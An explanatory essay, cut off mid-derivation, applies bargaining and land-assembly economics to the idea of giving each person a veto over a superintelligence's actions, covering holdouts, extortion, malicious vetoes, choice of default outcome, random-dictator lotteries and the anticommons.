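# Holdouts, Extortion and Malicious Vetoes When Everyone Can Block a Superintelligence

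## What it means to give every person a veto over a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. An individual veto over it is one person's power to stop an action it would otherwise take on behalf of everyone. If everyone alive holds such a veto, the AI works under a unanimity rule and acts only when nobody objects. The idea is part of a debate about alignment targets, the goals that designers might try to give a very powerful AI. Much of the analysis comes from an older problem in economics and law, in which a buyer needs the consent of every landowner on a block before building there.

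We assume that the superintelligence reliably follows its rule. Whether anyone can build such a machine is a separate and perhaps harder question, and answering it would not settle which rule the machine should follow. People disagree about almost everything, and any way of settling their disagreements leaves some of them vulnerable. Giving each person a veto protects them, but it also gives the same power to anyone who wants to be paid for consent or simply wants to spoil the outcome for others.

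### Why a vote may not be enough

Part of the appeal of a universal veto is that it addresses a complaint about consent. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), a column that followed the AI summit in Delhi, the technology critic Tristan Harris objects that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion who never agreed to it. By his account, the heads of the leading laboratories put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20% and are willing to take that risk. This complaint does not by itself require a veto, because a worldwide vote would also address it.

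The argument for going further comes from Thomas Cederborg, an AI researcher who studies what could go wrong if designers hit exactly the target they aimed at. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg imagines a machine that works out what billions of people want and then follows the Condorcet criterion, a standard principle of voting theory that selects an option if it beats every other in head-to-head votes. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and have a mild preference, other things equal, for seeing the remaining 49% hurt as badly as possible. Hurting the minority that badly beats every rival option by 51 to 49, so the machine does it. The majority doesn't have to hate the minority, because even a mild preference is enough when acting on it requires no sacrifice.

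Cederborg argues that voting among humans avoids this result because no government can turn on 49% of its population without losses or risk. A majority that barely cares about persecuting its neighbours will not vote for a civil war. With a superintelligence, the majority would have no civil war to fear. A veto restores an obstacle, since any one of the 49% can stop the plan. But while a government usually meets more resistance the more people it wrongs, under a unanimity rule a single objection is enough to stop either a massacre or a vaccine.

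Counting how strongly people feel, as well as how many they are, is meant to protect minorities, but it can let one person overrule everyone else. Cederborg considers a version in which the machine describes each person's wishes by a utility function (a number for how good each possible outcome is for that person), rescales the functions so that they all have the same variance, and picks the outcome with the highest total. The rescaling is supposed to stop anyone from dominating, but it gives enormous weight to a person who wants exactly one outcome and finds all others equally worthless. If there are *n* possible outcomes and each counts equally, the variance of his function is about 1/*n*, and bringing it up to 1 multiplies the value of his favourite by about √*n*. After the same rescaling, a person whose tastes run evenly from worst to best has a gap of only about 3.5 between the two.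 With 10²² possible outcomes, which is not many for a machine that can rearrange the world, the single-minded person's favourite has a value of 100 billion, and eight billion ordinary people can put at most about 28 billion against it, so the machine picks his favourite even if it is the worst outcome for all of them.

A reader who commented on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubted that the issue would arise, because the builders of the first such systems would rather have the systems follow the builders' instructions. Cederborg replied that an instruction-following AI only postpones the choice. Whoever controls it, perhaps a coalition of governments, may later launch an AI that acts for all of humanity, and would need a rule for it then.

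### The 2004 asymmetry between yes and no

The idea that a superintelligence should weigh refusals more heavily than requests dates back about two decades, to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), published in 2004. It proposed a machine that would do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The machine would act where these extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. Yudkowsky wrote that it should "listen carefully for 'no,'" and he made coherence easier to counter than to create. The machine needs less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about, and it needs more agreement the more specific the future it aims for.

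Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% probability that our distant future selves attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody now could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He wanted far more certainty behind an instruction to act than behind a warning, seemingly because predictions of what people would want after long reflection get less reliable the further they extend.

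None of this gives each person a veto. Coherence is a matter of degree and depends on how many people hold a preference and how strongly and clearly they hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, but a lone objector has almost no weight. Yudkowsky granted that a bloc of 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declined to rule this out in advance, because a programmer who wrote a list of inalienable rights into the machine would be imposing their own morality on everyone.

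He also considered and rejected starting from each person's own wishes. He argued that a collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, but a machine that starts from individuals cannot change the terms on which they interact, so any mistake in those terms is permanent. In the same essay he moved the asymmetry from the machine's starting rule to something it might adopt later, partly because he feared requiring "unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could improve the rules. That concern applies much more strongly to a veto for everyone. The only true veto in the essay belongs to a single appointed person, a "Last Judge" who might look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer yes or no.

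Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) comes closer to a personal veto. Under its rule, the machine ignores any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of counting it. This prevents the 51% case, since the minority would hardly approve of counting a preference to see them hurt. But the rule only filters the preferences about her that go into the machine. If the machine floods a valley to make electricity and a family loses its farm, the rule does not help them, because the flooding need not result from anyone's preference about that family. Cederborg considers this kind of influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

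No proposal published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give every individual a veto over what a superintelligence does. The closest ones give the power to refuse to states or to a representative assembly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for AI chips that enforce an agreed set of rules, suggests that giving every approver a veto might be good, because AI development would then need the consent of all major stakeholders, by which it mainly means states. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants governments to prohibit the technology outright, and points to a bill to that effect that Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced on 8 September. Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly representative of humanity decide the pace of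 development, so a lone dissenter could be overruled much as in a vote.

Even vetoes held by states could encourage a rushed launch. Cederborg imagines that launching a superintelligence requires a resolution of the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. If governments agree on a design but want more time to check it, waiting risks deadlock, because a new movement could take power in any one of the five. They therefore have a reason to launch at once.

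### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Suppose a superintelligence acts for a community of 100 people, each of whom can veto its proposals. It proposes something that would make 99 of them 10 units better off each and the remaining person, Ana, 20 units worse off. The units measure how much better or worse off people are by their own judgment, and people can transfer them to one another. The surplus, or total gains minus total losses, is 990 − 20 = 970. If anyone vetoes, nothing happens and everybody stays at zero, the default outcome that bargaining theorists call the disagreement point.

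Because Ana loses, the action is not a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off by their own preferences. Compensation can make it one. Ana's reservation price, the smallest payment for which she would willingly consent, is a little over 20. If the other 99 give her 21, each pays about 0.21 and keeps about 9.79. The veto works best in cases like this, because without it the others could have taken the 20 from her without compensation.

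Ana may also turn down 21 and ask for 500. The others would then pay about 5.05 each and keep 4.95, which is still better than nothing, so they might well agree. She is now a holdout, someone with a real loss who refuses consent to get more than her reservation price. The most she could extract is 990, the others' total gain, regardless of how much she loses.

Ben would gain 10 units, like most people, but he announces that he will veto unless the others pay him. This is extortion, because he would lose his 10 units by vetoing and has no other reason to do it. His demand works only if the others believe he might carry out the threat.

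Cleo also gains 10, but she wants the others to lose. She is a malicious veto-holder, someone who values the blocking, or the harm, for its own sake. Even weak malice can lead her to block. Everyone else together gains 960 (98 people gain 10 each and Ana loses 20), so if each unit they gain bothers Cleo by 0.011 units, her displeasure totals 10.56, more than her own gain. In a community of a million, malice ten thousand times weaker would be enough.

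All that reaches the machine, in each case, is a veto.

| Who vetoes | Material effect of the action on that person | Motive | Remedy that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, sincerely | −20 | to avoid a real loss | pay a little over 20, or drop the action |
| Ana, holding out | −20 | to get 500 | let someone else set the price |
| Ben | +10 | to get paid for dropping a threat | refuse to pay |
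| Cleo | +10 | to make the others lose | disregard or overrule the objection |

Each remedy does harm when applied to the wrong motive. Paying objectors is right for a sincere Ana, but it rewards Ben and invites the other 98 people who gain to copy him. Refusing to pay anyone defeats Ben but leaves Ana to choose between losing 20 and blocking a surplus of 970. Letting an outsider set the price can end Ana's holdout, but a price of 15 would leave her 5 short, and no price is right if money can't replace what she stands to lose. Overruling Cleo requires telling her apart from Ana, and Cleo has every reason to pass herself off as Ana.

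### What a designer has to settle

The force of every threat depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the action is blocked. Suppose that the action would have stopped a disease, and that without it everyone loses 5. Ana's reservation price falls to just over 15, because she is now comparing a loss of 20 with a loss of 5. But the most that the others would pay rises from 990 to 1,485, because each of them now has 15 at stake. Ana therefore has more bargaining power, even though the action harms her less relative to the default. Other defaults are possible, including a lottery that hands all power to one person. The hardware proposal has a milder default for states, in which a country that rejects new rules for its chips could go back to a baseline set. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that major states would probably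 refuse a baseline that shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

The default also determines whether the AI can do anything. Cederborg thinks no action by a powerful AI, including inaction, could be a Pareto improvement for billions of people, so a rule that allows only Pareto improvements rules out every option. This is slightly overstated if the default is inaction, because doing nothing then leaves everyone where they were, but an AI that may only do nothing is of little use.

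A veto system must also either allow or ban the sale of consent. A ban removes Ben's reason to threaten and Ana's reason to hold out. But it also stops Ana from accepting 21, so she vetoes the action and the surplus is lost, unless the machine can build her compensation into the action from the start. If sales were allowed and all 99 people who gain copied Ben by asking for 20 each, their demands would total 1,980, twice what the action gives them, and the benefit would go unused. Economists call this outcome an anticommons.

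A veto rule has to settle whose objections count. Yudkowsky worried that the extrapolated wishes of infants, or of people with Alzheimer's disease, might not include a wish for what most adults would call rescue. The rule also has to settle which reasons count. Cleo's displeasure is a real preference, and if the rule counts it, the action makes her worse off, so compensating Ana no longer produces a Pareto improvement. Finally, the rule might count the objections people actually make or those they would make on reflection. Yudkowsky was cautious about counting actual objections because Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the America of 2000, so some sincere vetoes may express little more than shock at the unfamiliar.

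A designer must also decide whether anyone can override a veto. Lawyers distinguish a property rule, under which others can take a right only with the holder's consent, from a liability rule, under which they can take it for a price that someone else sets. Eminent domain, the state's power to take private land for public use if it pays compensation, is an example of a liability rule. If an assessor values Ana's loss at 25, she is paid that amount and ends up 5 ahead, but she can't stop the action and depends entirely on the assessor.

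The last choice is what limits, if any, to put on the veto itself. A rule might ration vetoes, require a reason, or set a deadline for objecting. If each person had only one veto, Ben would have to use his on a bluff and lose protection he might need later, and Cleo could block only once. But eight billion people could still stop eight billion actions.

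## Deciding what happens when someone vetoes

The worse life would be for people after a veto, the more they will give up to prevent one. Because of the mild disease in the earlier example, Ana would accept less in return for not vetoing, and the others would give her more. A deadlier disease can give Ben far more power, though how much depends on whether he can catch it.

### One veto under two defaults

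Under a harmless default, life goes on as before if Ben vetoes. He misses out on a gain of 10, and the other 99 people miss out on a combined 960, which is the most they would pay for his consent.

Now suppose the action is a cure for a disease that will otherwise kill 30 of the 100 people, though nobody knows which 30. If each person counts their own death as a loss of 1,000 units, everyone expects to lose 300 under this default. Even Ana is now 280 better off with the action, and each of the other 98 is 310 better off. The most they would pay Ben rises from 960 to 30,660.

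But Ben can catch the disease too. He would now lose 310 by vetoing, up from 10. So although the deadlier default makes his threat more valuable, it also gives the others more reason to doubt that he would carry it out.

Economists often predict the outcome of such bargaining with a formula that John Nash proposed in 1950. If *xᵢ* is what a deal gives person *i* and *dᵢ* is what the default would give her, Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the default, (*x₁* − *d₁*)(*x₂* − *d₂*)…(*xₙ* − *dₙ*). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, reviews the case for it. Nash's is the only rule that leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off, treats people alike, does not depend on the scale used to measure each person's welfare, and gives the same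 answer when unchosen options are removed. It also matches a standard model of haggling, in which people take turns making offers and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks end and everyone gets the default.

When people can pay one another, the product is largest if everyone gains the same amount over the default. Under the harmless default the surplus is 970, so each of the 100 people ends up with 9.7. Ana receives 29.7, which covers her loss and leaves her with 9.7, and the others pay 0.3 each. Ben does no better than anyone else, because everyone else has a veto too. If the disease threatens everyone equally, the surplus over the default is 30,970. Each person then gains 309.7 from a starting point of −300, and so still ends up with 9.7.

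The result changes if Ben is immune. His default is then 0 while everyone else's is −300, and the surplus is 30,670. Each person gains 306.7, so Ben ends up with 306.7 and everyone else with 6.7. Ben gets more even if he never made a threat or planned anything. In this model, what a veto-holder ends up with depends on how much safer than the others he would be if the talks failed, and the severity of the default matters only through that gap.

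### Candidates for the default

Suppose again that Ben can catch the disease and that the factory making the cure has to stand on Ana's land. How much the others would pay for Ben's consent depends heavily on what happens if he vetoes.

| Default | What follows Ben's veto | Most the others would pay Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No superintelligence at all | the disease runs its course, and everyone is at −300 | 30,660 |
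| Present state of affairs | the machine keeps everyone as well off as today, at 0 | 960 |
| Inaction on this proposal only | the machine offers a slower cure, and everyone is at −50 | 5,910 |
| Proceeding without Ben | the others get the cure and he doesn't | 0 |
| Random dictator | one person, chosen by lot, decides everything | depends on what that person wants |

A world without superintelligence seems a natural standard for consent, since it guarantees that building the machine leaves nobody worse off. But it leaves people exposed to every disaster the machine could have prevented, which is why Ben's price is so high, and someone has to work out what would have happened without the machine. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as davidad, uses a standard of this kind in *A list of core AI safety problems*, which describes a plan for keeping powerful AI under control. He would penalise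 a machine for moving the world away from the path it would have followed if no powerful AI took any action. A reader asked how he would define that distance, given that anything the machine does will have countless small effects on the future. Davidad had already noticed that such a machine also has a reason to take control of irrelevant things and hold them to the predicted path. His remedy is to make it deeply uncertain about what people will do, so that leaving them alone is its best way of staying close to that path.

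If the default is to preserve the present state of affairs, a person with a year to live must be kept alive, whereas without a superintelligence she would die. The machine must therefore be able to act on this default without anyone's consent. The default also carries today's inequalities into every later bargain. On Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page that develops Yudkowsky's CEV proposal, one commenter imagined becoming dictator of the world and wanting to treat everyone decently. He thought people would justifiably object whether he divided all resources equally or did nothing. If one person owns 90 and another owns 10, and cooperation would add 100, Nash's solution gives them 140 and 60 when the default is doing nothing, and 100 each when it is equal division.

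Inaction on a single proposal is milder, because the machine can propose something else. In the table it offers a slower cure, which reduces Ben's price to 5,910. That works only if Ben cannot veto the slower cure too. If he can, the community's alternative is again no cure, and his price goes back up to match. The designer can prevent this by naming a fallback that needs nobody's consent, but then the choice of fallback matters more than the rule about vetoes.

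Proceeding without the objector removes Ben's power, because the others can achieve just as much without him and his refusal only loses him his own cure. Ray and Vohra (2024) model bargaining in which groups can act on their own. Each group has its own threats, but it can threaten only what would survive the threats of the smaller groups inside it. This matters here because the 99 who leave Ben out must still agree among themselves. If they can't also leave out the next person who asks for money, she will have the same power Ben had.

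The same default doesn't protect Ana. The machine can withhold a cure from Ben, but it can't build the factory on Ana's land without affecting her. Proceeding as if she didn't exist means taking the land, so her veto would be useless in the very case people want one for. This default therefore suits only benefits that the machine can deliver to some people without affecting the rest.

### Inaction when a superintelligence already runs things

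All of this assumes we can tell doing something from doing nothing. That is easy on the day of the launch and gets harder afterwards. Suppose the machine has controlled a dam for years, and heavy rain is coming. If it opens the gates, the water floods Ana's farm downstream. If it keeps them shut, the reservoir floods a town above the dam. Inaction could mean leaving the gates where they are, following the machine's usual schedule, or switching the machine off and leaving the dam to anyone who still knows how to run it. Each reading harms different people. If Ana can veto opening the gates and a townsman can veto keeping them shut, they can rule out both options, but one of them will still happen.

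A designer might let the default move, so that each new proposal starts from wherever the last one left things. People can then be exploited without ever losing a vote. Suppose the machine offers to supply a community's water, and each person who gives up a private well gains 1. Everyone accepts except Ben, who keeps his well. When the arrangement comes up for renewal a year later, a veto would stop the pumps, and each of the other 99 people would lose 300 while Ben would lose nothing. Nash's solution now gives Ben about 298 and leaves everyone else at about −2. The others accepted the machine's offer freely, but they end up worse off than before it was made.

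Ben obtained this position by giving up one unit. *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats* (2016) models the same temptation in partnerships such as marriages and employment, where a partner can make a choice that raises her future bargaining power but reduces what the couple or firm gains now. If the whole community expects Ben's trick, everyone will keep a well, and nobody will benefit from the machine's water.

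To prevent this, the default could be to continue whatever the machine is currently doing, so that the pumps keep running when Ben objects. But then every routine becomes nearly impossible to repeal. If the water comes from a lake that is slowly drying up, one farmer who profits from the pumping could block any change until the lake is gone. Or the designer could permanently set the default to the world that would have existed without the launch. The default would then no longer shift with the machine's actions, but that hypothetical world would differ more from the real one each year, and after a century nobody alive would have existed in it.

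### Making the default worse on purpose

In the cases so far, nobody has chosen the default in order to hurt anyone. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to bargainers who make threats. Each side first announces what it will do if the talks fail, and these threats together form the default. The two sides then bargain, and they carry out the threats only if they don't reach an agreement.

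If the two can pay each other and a deal is worth *T* in total, Nash's solution gives the first person (*T* + *d₁* − *d₂*)/2. She gains from any threat that would hurt the other person more than her. A threat that would hurt her by 1 and the other person by 3 raises her payoff by 1, even though she would never want to carry it out. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that schemes of this kind reward people for inventing nastier ways to hurt their opponents. If you acquire a weapon you don't want to use, and I would pay $1,000 to avoid it, I owe you $500 for not using it.

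A fixed default prevents people from announcing new threats, but it doesn't stop them from changing the conditions that determine how bad the default is. In the earlier example, if an old medicine would limit everyone else's loss without the cure to 50, Nash's solution gives the immune Ben 59.2. If he secretly destroys the medicine before the talks begin, the others' default falls to −300 and his payoff rises to 306.7. A rule that uses whatever default exists when the talks begin would therefore reward him for the sabotage.

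Threats of this sort are weak because carrying them out usually hurts the person who made them. Once the talks have failed, Ben has no reason to give up his own cure. Abreu and Pearce write in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two people deal with each other repeatedly and can make contracts. A superintelligence could make enforcement easier still by accepting a binding instruction to veto on Ben's behalf unless he gets paid. Ben would then no longer need the resolve to lose 10 units when the time comes.

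Diffractor suggests building the default only from plans that people would really want to follow if the talks broke down. Each person's plan must be their best response to everyone else's, and people may coordinate their plans using a shared random signal. Game theorists call such a set of plans a correlated equilibrium. Ben's threat to block a cure he wants would not qualify. Diffractor calls the proposal unsatisfying because there are usually many such sets of plans and no obvious way to pick a fair one. With more than two people, it is also hard to say what a group could achieve alone, since that depends on whether everyone else is cooperating or fighting.

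One reader pointed out that a person who can commit to a policy in advance might sensibly commit to a harsh fallback, so we can't dismiss such a fallback as something they would never do. The same reader suggested that the default should reflect what actually happens when bargaining fails, but noted that we never see the outcome of a conflict that people avoid.

The Arbital page describes a procedure meant to keep the default from influencing anyone's vote. After working out what everyone would want on reflection, the machine predicts whether the project's contributors, also on reflection, would find the result acceptable. If not, it repeats the process, leaving out the wishes of anyone who would disregard other people if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject this result too, the machine shuts down safely. In predicting their answers, the machine removes any thought about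 what would follow a refusal, so nobody can reject a tolerable result in the hope of getting a better one. The machine can do this because the voters are predictions it can edit, whereas a living person with a veto knows the default and can bargain accordingly.

### A dictator chosen by lot

Under a random-dictator default, if people fail to agree, the machine picks one of them by lot and does whatever that person wants. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) analyses the two-person case, in which each has an equal chance of being chosen. The chosen person can pick any feasible outcome, unless another would be just as good for him and better for the other person. Suppose two people want to divide 100 coins, and each values coins at the square root of their number. The lottery gives each person a half chance of getting all 100 coins, which are worth 10 to him, so it is worth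 5 on average. An even split is worth about 7.1 to each. Both prefer to agree, and neither can gain by stalling.

The lottery entered the debate about superintelligence from ethics. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asked how someone should act if she doesn't know which moral theory is true. He proposed that she imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and let the delegates bargain. The delegates must act as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that a theory with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of getting its way, although no lottery takes place. If they expected a majority vote, a theory with 51% would have no reason to bargain. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea more fully in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021). They prefer a version that uses proportional chances voting, in which an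 option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

Arbital's account of CEV uses the parliament to combine the wishes of all living people, with delegates who now represent individuals. The parliament is appealing because a minority can use its limited influence on what it cares about most. For instance, animal-rights activists wouldn't need to seize control of the machine to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

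Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes what happens if the people with strong feelings want to hurt others. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the machine to punish them as severely as possible. The fanatics' delegates will vote for this maximum punishment, because under the supposed lottery even a few votes give it some chance of happening. The heretics' delegates believe in the same lottery, so they look for a deal to remove the danger. The fanatics propose that everyone vote for a lesser punishment, because they prefer its certainty to a small chance of the maximum. The heretics accept if they fear that small chance more than the certain lesser punishment, which is likely when the machine can devise extremely severe punishments. In Cederborg's illustration, the lesser punishment is worse than anything in human history.

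Suppose heaven is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. If 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves and the other 99% agree on heaven, the lottery gives the others an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would accept nothing and let the 1% have the whole future. If hell were 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, their expected value would be −99.01, and they would agree to a guaranteed outcome 99 times as bad as heaven is good. In general, a fraction *p* of the population can push the others' expected value to zero or below if hell is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as heaven is good. That ratio is 999,999 for one person in a million, 99 for one in a hundred and only 4 for one in five. A later reviewer of Cederborg's post used a group of five with one sadist to show that the problem does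 not depend on extreme torture.

An individual veto doesn't help the heretics, because vetoing the lesser punishment brings on the lottery, which they fear more. If the designer instead tells the delegates that the majority wins, there is no lottery to exploit, but a narrow majority can again do whatever it likes to everyone else.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page accepting the objection. He called it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline", and included himself among those who might have missed the point. He argued that the lottery gives enormous power to people who want to ruin things for others, because it usually takes far less to make someone's life terrible than to make it correspondingly good. He didn't propose another default for the parliament, and added only that humans of present intelligence probably shouldn't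 try to implement CEV anyway.

### Can the lottery be repaired?

One reply to Cederborg is that no sensible measure of welfare has a hell 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, the lesser and the maximum punishment may be almost equally bad, and the heretics then have no reason to accept the lesser one to avoid a small chance of the maximum. A reader compared the thought experiment to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising an immense reward with a minuscule probability. Cederborg agreed that the heretics would refuse if the two punishments were about equally bad. But he expects that a superintelligence could devise something far worse than any punishment people can understand, and he doesn't consider a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, minuscule.

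Limiting how bad hell can be reduces the damage, but the hateful still have an advantage. Suppose heaven is worth 1 and hell is worth −1. The others then expect 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 from the lottery, so they would give up as much as 0.02 to avoid it. If the 1% wanted something useless to everyone else, the others would expect 0.99 and would give up at most 0.01. The hateful minority can therefore get twice as much as the harmless one, and its advantage grows with the severity of what it wants to do.

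Forum discussions of the parliament suggested a more technical fix. Some worried that a delegate might threaten to vote against something important so that the others would use up their influence to stop him. A commenter noted that this would matter less if a small share of the votes gave a less than proportional chance of winning. If the chances depended on the squares of the shares, for example, 1% of the delegates would have about a 0.01% chance, and hell would have to be about 9,800 times as bad as heaven is good before the others preferred nothing to the gamble. But the animal-rights activists would lose influence at the same rate, so the parliament would behave more like a majority vote.

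Others objected to the design itself, arguing that a good procedure should never make threats profitable. That is a reasonable demand in Ben's case, and one way to meet it is to commit firmly to not giving in to him. The fanatics are different because they aren't threatening anything they would rather not do. They think heretics deserve punishment, and they would order it if the lottery picked them, even if nobody could learn of it or offer them anything. Their plan therefore passes Diffractor's test for an honest fallback. The restriction in the 2008 model doesn't stop them either, because they want the cruelty and wouldn't find a kinder outcome just as good. Refusing to bargain would only trigger the lottery, which they would be content with. I think this decisively answers the objection about threats, and it's why Cederborg's remedy keeps hostile preferences about a person out of the negotiation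 unless she approves of counting them.

The same argument arose over davidad's plan. He thinks designers have a duty to propose actions that come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for everyone, and his list suggests finding them with Nash's bargaining solution and a random-dictator default. Cederborg objected that a few fanatics would dominate this negotiation too. Davidad replied that the person chosen by lot could only select among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, and that punishing heretics is not one of them because it leaves the heretics worse off than in that world.

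This combines two of the candidate defaults and helps a great deal. If the world without superintelligence has a value of 0, the worst a fanatic can do to the others is leave them in that world. The others expect at least 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 from the lottery, so a hateful minority has no more power over them than a harmless one of the same size.

Cederborg accepted that this was an important difference and raised two further problems. Some fanatics would consider any world in which heretics escape punishment worse than a world without the machine, and a couple of them might be enough to rule out every Pareto improvement. If the designer avoids that by leaving some people out, those people lose their protection. Cederborg imagines a negotiation between Bob, who wants half of humanity punished, and Dave, who wants people's lives to be good on average. They could settle on a future that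 is wonderful for half of humanity and dreadful for the other half.

Even when everyone counts, the protection guarantees each person only that they will be no worse off than they would have been without superintelligence. If a disease would have left everybody at −300, then an outcome that leaves the heretics at −299 and delights everyone else is a Pareto improvement, and a fanatic chosen by lot could select it.

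## Why agreement fails when everyone must consent

People can fail to agree on an action that would benefit them all, even when the default is sensible and nobody wants to hurt anyone. This can happen because each wants a larger share of the gain or because nobody can tell who would really lose. Economists know the dispute over shares best from land assembly, where a developer can't build until every owner on the block has sold.

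### Buying a block one plot at a time

Suppose ten people each own a plot they value at 100, and a developer values the whole block at 2,000, so the surplus is 1,000. She buys the plots one at a time, and she and each owner evenly split the gain that their deal makes possible. If talks break down, she can resell her plots for 100 each, but she loses anything she paid above that.

The last owner is in the strongest position. Without his plot the developer has nine ordinary plots worth 900, and with it she has a block worth 2,000. The deal creates 1,000 on top of the 100 that the plot is worth to him. He gets half of that surplus and sells for 600. Her payments to the other nine don't affect his price, because she has already made them. The ninth owner faces a developer who expects to keep only 500 after dealing with the tenth, so he gets a premium of 250. The premium halves with each earlier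 owner, so the first to sign gets a premium of about 1. The developer also ends up with about 1. If a survey of the site costs 5, she never starts, and the whole surplus is lost.

An owner who sells first gets 101 and an owner who sells last gets 600, so each owner has a reason to delay signing, even if he has no special attachment to his land.

How much the last owner gets depends on how much each side loses by waiting. In a standard model of haggling with rapid offers, each side's share is inversely proportional to the rate at which delay reduces its gains. If the developer loses 10% a year to interest on her loan and the owner loses only 2%, he gets five-sixths of the 1,000. If he needs the money soon and she doesn't, the shares could be reversed. The same applies to a veto over a cure, where an immune Ben can stall for as long as he likes.

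### Contracts that bind only if everyone signs

The developer can protect herself by making each contract conditional on all the others. She then pays nothing until all ten owners have signed, so no owner can take advantage of money she has already spent. If all eleven people bargain at once and reach the Nash bargaining solution, each gains about 91, so the developer keeps about 91 instead of 1.

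Signing last still carries a weaker advantage. If nine owners have agreed to a premium of 50 each, the tenth knows that 550 of the 1,000 surplus is left, and an even split with the developer gives him 275. The developer could remove this advantage with a clause that extends any better price to all ten owners. Each extra unit for the last owner would then cost her ten units, and she could offer each owner a premium of at most 100.

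A superintelligence could go further by making everyone a single conditional offer at once and never revising it. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* studies one party contracting with many others when each contract affects the rest, as when a buyer collects shares in a company. If that party can make each person's terms depend on the others' replies, it achieves an efficient outcome, partly by threatening anyone who deviates with the harshest possible punishment. A machine under a unanimity rule can't make such a threat, because a person who refuses gets the default.

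Segal also finds that the efficient outcome disappears if the process is noisy and the number of people grows faster than the noise shrinks. Each person's reply then rarely decides the outcome, so people have little reason to concede. Mistakes alone would cause trouble for a worldwide veto, because if one person in a million objects by accident, eight billion people produce 8,000 accidental vetoes. A machine that counts them all never acts, but if it ignores the first few thousand objections, nobody has a veto any more.

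### Empty shops and busy kiosks

A resource with too many gatekeepers may go unused even if nobody is trying to buy the whole of it. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) takes its main example from Moscow after the fall of communism, where many shops stood empty while traders did good business from kiosks on the pavement outside. Heller identified thirteen official and semi-official bodies that had a say over the use of a commercial building. Under Soviet rule their formal powers had mattered little, because they could rarely act on their own. Afterwards each could hold up a tenant and ask for something in return for its consent.

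In 1982 the property scholar Frank Michelman described, as a theoretical possibility, the reverse of a commons. Anyone may graze sheep on a commons, and nobody may stop them. In Michelman's case, nobody may use a thing without everyone else's permission. A unanimity rule over a superintelligence would create the same arrangement for everything the machine might do.

Moscow's shops may not be a good example of vetoes keeping property unused. Nobody had counted the empty ones, and twelve years after Heller's article, Sawers argued in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* that the kiosks had more ordinary causes. Small traders couldn't borrow the money to fit out a shop, and small, mobile businesses could more easily avoid taxes, bribes and gangsters. Informal trade also outweighs formal shops in most poor countries, including many where property rights are not fragmented.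 Heller had assumed that corruption was about equally bad for homes and businesses, which would leave the number of vetoes as the main difference between them. But Sawers cites an estimate that Russian businesses paid more than ten times as much in bribes as individuals did.

Sawers points out that calling something an anticommons requires judging that people use it too little. Heller thought that Moscow's shared flats, where several families used one kitchen, were slow to become private apartments because too many tenants could refuse. But a slow conversion could let the tenants keep a home in the city centre. With any veto, then, an unused resource may be a sign that the veto is protecting someone.

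### How modest prices add up

Economists can model the anticommons mathematically. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the basic case in 1838, with one monopolist who sells copper and another who sells zinc to makers of brass. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) applies the same reasoning to a parking lot where one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both. If the seller of green permits raises her price, some drivers stay away and the seller of red permits loses money, but the first seller has no reason to take that loss into account.

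To apply this to vetoes, suppose a superintelligence keeps finding projects that harm nobody and whose beneficiaries would pay for them, with the amounts they would pay spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each of *n* people sets one fixed price for consenting to any project. If the prices add up to *P*, only projects worth at least *P* go ahead, so the share that does is *Q* = 1 − *P*. A person who charges *p* earns an average of *pQ* per project. If she raises *p* slightly while the other prices stay the same, she gains income in proportion to *Q* from the projects that still go ahead and loses income in proportion to *p* from those that no longer do, so her income is highest when *p* = *Q*.

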